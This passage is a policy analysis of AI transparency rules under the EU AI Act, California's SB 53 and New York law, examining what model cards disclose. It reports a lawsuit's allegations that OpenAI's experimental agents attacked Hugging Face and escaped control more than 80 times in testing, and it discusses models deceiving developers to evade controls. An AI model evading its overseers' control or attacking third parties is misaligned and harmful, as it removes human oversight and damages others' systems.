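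The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce such risks. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, mostly in areas such as usage policies. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

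The next table uses GPT-6 Astra to show what each law would make public. It assumes that Astra exceeds all the computing thresholds and treats New York's law as if it were already in force.

| Information about Astra | California and New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Public | Regulator, and companies building on the model |
| Summary of the tests behind the "Critical" cyber rating | Public | Regulator, with a public summary in some cases |
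| Score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not required | Regulator, as part of the evaluation results |
| Number of attempts behind the 99.79% prompt injection score | Not required | Regulator, as part of the method |
| Summary of the training data | Not required | Public |

OpenAI's card already covers the public items in the first two rows. None of the three laws would require public disclosure of the settings missing from the prompt injection figure, although European officials could ask for them.

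### Models that never had a card

These laws tie public reports to release, but a model can cause harm before then. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet assessed these allegations, but the alleged number of incidents is far higher than a reader of OpenAI's cards could have guessed.

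SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule the developer sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's open-records law. Starting in 2027, the office will report each year to the legislature and governor on safety incidents, without naming companies.

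Even the duty to report incidents may not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but each of the other conditions is open to dispute. The public may still learn about such cases through voluntary disclosure by the companies involved.

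California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, 2026, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The first page of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments. It also alleges that OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to get more information than the public already has.

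OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but now wants a stronger law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August 2026, it argued that the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). A large company may sincerely want stricter rules and also benefit from them if smaller competitors would find them harder to meet.

### Federal action

No federal law requires a developer to publish a model card. Bills to regulate the most advanced models were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had passed. The administration has mostly relied on formally voluntary arrangements. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting in October to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. The government has also sought early access to new models. This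 may help officials judge a release, but it adds nothing to a public card unless the developer or the government publishes the officials' findings.

Duball also reports on a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, even if no law required those companies to publish anything. A developer that promises strong safeguards in a model card could have to defend those claims, a risk it could avoid by not issuing a card. A ban on misleading statements can therefore discourage disclosure unless the law also requires it.

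### Whether mandates have changed disclosure

The laws' clearest effect so far is on safety frameworks. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations", and the four risks it covers are the same four that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI probably would not have written a second framework in this form without the laws. But the company then published three cards without the framework's tiers, so the framework has not yet changed what readers learn from the cards.

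The effect on the cards themselves is harder to establish. Legal pressure may explain why xAI published its first card in the month the EU's duties began, but xAI had also faced weeks of public criticism. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day it released the model, but it was publishing cards on launch day long before any law required it. A convincing study would compare the same developers' cards before and after January 2026, and check whether cards for models just above California's computing threshold gained information that cards for models just below it did not. Secrecy about computing power would make the second comparison difficult.

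Critics of mandates worry that companies will do the minimum. SB 53 allows this because a short, uninformative summary can include everything the law requires. The boilerplate environmental sections on Hugging Face show how easily this can happen. More detailed requirements would help only if testers agreed on what to measure. An analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology raises this objection to an OpenAI policy blueprint, whose proposals include comparable transparency reports and audits. It argues that these depend on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

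Legal caution could also make cards vaguer. California punishes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a loose one. A company that commits to ten hours of outside testing for each model clearly breaks its framework if it provides only eight, but almost any amount would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" testing. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how ambiguity can help a company accused of a breach. A developer can also legally weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. No study has yet measured whether cards or frameworks have become less specific since the law took effect.

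The two state laws place little burden on small developers. Those below the computing threshold have no duties under them. A company above the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts about its model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements. Publishing those facts would take a small fraction of the effort of training the model, and SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The EU's rules cover much smaller models, although they exempt many freely available ones from part of the paperwork.

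The penalties may be too low to deter large companies. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to face it. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, while the EU's maximum would be 3%, or $300 million. A lawsuit or a public accusation may deter companies more than the penalty does, but both depend on someone noticing what is missing from a card.

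*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach as a first step. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be outdated, so SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state power to check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the confidential summaries. The report also notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which makes California's early decisions more important. If the state accepts cards without the tiers a company promised, developers elsewhere will have little reason to include them.
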